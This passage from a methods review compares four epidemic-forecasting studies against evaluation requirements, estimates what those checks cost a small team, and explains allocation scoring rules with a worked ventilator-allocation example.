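| Requirement | Chandra and colleagues (India) | Jafari and colleagues (US flu-like illness) | Panja and colleagues (EpiCastBench) | Lyu and colleagues (SpatialEpiBench) |
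|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results at each lead | In charts only; tables pool four days | Yes, weeks 1 to 4 | No, pooled over each horizon | Yes, though the main results are pooled |
| Baselines | None; only LSTM variants | First-order ARIMA | One, described as the last value | Last value, first-order ARIMA and DLinear; seasonal rule on four datasets |
| Many origins | Daily, within one period | Weekly, within one period | Probably one per dataset and horizon | Yes, with regular retraining |
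| Data as known at the time | No; scaling also used the maximum of the whole series | Yes | No, archived series | No, final data |
| Whole waves | No, the national test starts just after a peak | Probably several winters | Rarely; at most 30 days or 12 weeks, or 24 months for monthly data | Yes, with separate outbreak scores |
| Uncertainty on the difference | Spread over 30 runs only | None in the main results | Rank tests across datasets; one random seed | Intervals from resampling months |
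| Probabilistic scores | No | No | No | No |
| Release | Software | Code, data and trained models | Code and data | Code and data |

None of the four studies meets every requirement, and none scores probabilistic forecasts. Lyu and colleagues come closest on baselines, forecast origins and uncertainty. Only Jafari and colleagues used the data available at each origin. Combining the two designs would meet most of the requirements. The three papers from 2026 announce code and data but not the individual forecasts, so checking their scores requires rerunning the models.

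In another experiment by Jafari and colleagues, retraining PatchTST every 200 weeks gave exactly the same average error as training it once, which suggests that their test period was no longer than about 200 weeks. Under the straight-line pattern, 200 weeks would provide at most 50 independent forecast origins at a four-week lead, plus a modest increase for the ten regions. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as the mixture model's 44% lower RMSE than ARIMA at week 4, but probably not enough to distinguish between the leading networks, whose errors differ by a few percent.

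The missing items weaken some claims more than others. The study by Chandra and colleagues didn't test any simple rules, so it can't support a claim that LSTMs forecast better than they do. Lyu and colleagues used final data, but this is less of a problem for their negative conclusion because the baseline received the corrected figures too. Their result could still change in real time if a network handled incomplete reports better than the baseline did.

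### Is the list too costly for a small study?

Most of the eight requirements need little computing, so researchers with one computer can meet them without the resources of a large laboratory. The last-value and seasonal baselines require no training, and a table of errors by lead only rearranges errors the researchers already have. A complete set of forecasts for 150 weekly origins, ten regions, four leads and 23 quantiles contains 138,000 numbers, which fit in a small file.

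Repeated training takes the most computing time. Retraining every eight weeks over 150 origins takes 19 fits, and running each one ten times makes 190. At two minutes per fit, this takes a little over six hours. Larger networks can be much slower. Graph WaveNet, one of the spatial networks that Lyu and colleagues tested, exceeded their 24-hour limit on three of the 11 datasets. A small study could reasonably use fewer runs for such a model if it reports the spread between them.

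Hub archives also provide strong, ready-made comparators. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares the foundation model of that name, given only past incidence as input, with a hub ensemble on acute respiratory infections and ILI. The model was competitive at short leads and beat the ensemble at longer ones, especially on acute respiratory infections. A small team could run a similar comparison without training a model, though the earlier cautions about revised data and pretraining overlap would still apply.

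Old versions of the data and extra seasons are harder to obtain, and for some diseases they don't exist. A study without them can still be worth publishing if it makes a narrower claim, for example that a network forecast better than repeating the last observed value in one city during one winter. The full list applies to the stronger claim that a method forecasts epidemics better in general.

### Does average error miss what matters for decisions?

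A forecast can have a low average error and still lead to poor decisions. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, distinguish a forecast's quality, meaning how closely it matches the outcome, from its value for a particular decision. They consider an official who must divide a fixed supply of a resource, such as ventilators, among several places. The official uses the forecast to choose the division with the lowest expected unmet need. The allocation score is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided, so zero is the best possible score.

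In their example, the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, so the best split of the supply is 1 to 4. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10. With 5 units, the places receive 1 and 4, and 6 units of need go unmet. The same amount would go unmet with perfect foresight, so the score is 0. With 10 units, the places receive 2 and 8, and 2 units of need go unmet. Only 1 would go unmet with perfect foresight, so the score is 1.

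A second forecast with means of 2 and 8 leads to the same division and so the same allocation score. But its medians are closer to the actual needs, with a total absolute error of 4.8 compared with 7.5. The second forecast therefore scores better on absolute error, although both are equally useful for dividing a fixed supply. The difference would matter to someone deciding how many ventilators to buy.

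Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US COVID-19 admissions before and during the Omicron wave, which peaked in January 2022. The models' ranking by this score could differ substantially from their ranking by WIS. The objection is therefore right that average error doesn't fully measure usefulness. However, the allocations were hypothetical and the analysis covers a single wave, so those rankings also have the uncertainty described above.

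A decision score works best as an addition to the list. Each score applies to a specific decision, so choosing the decision after seeing the results would give a team another way to favour its own model. A study that claims to help hospitals should therefore name the decision and its score in advance, and report the score alongside the error at each lead time. If the study also releases its full predictive distributions, a health department facing a different decision can calculate the score it needs.
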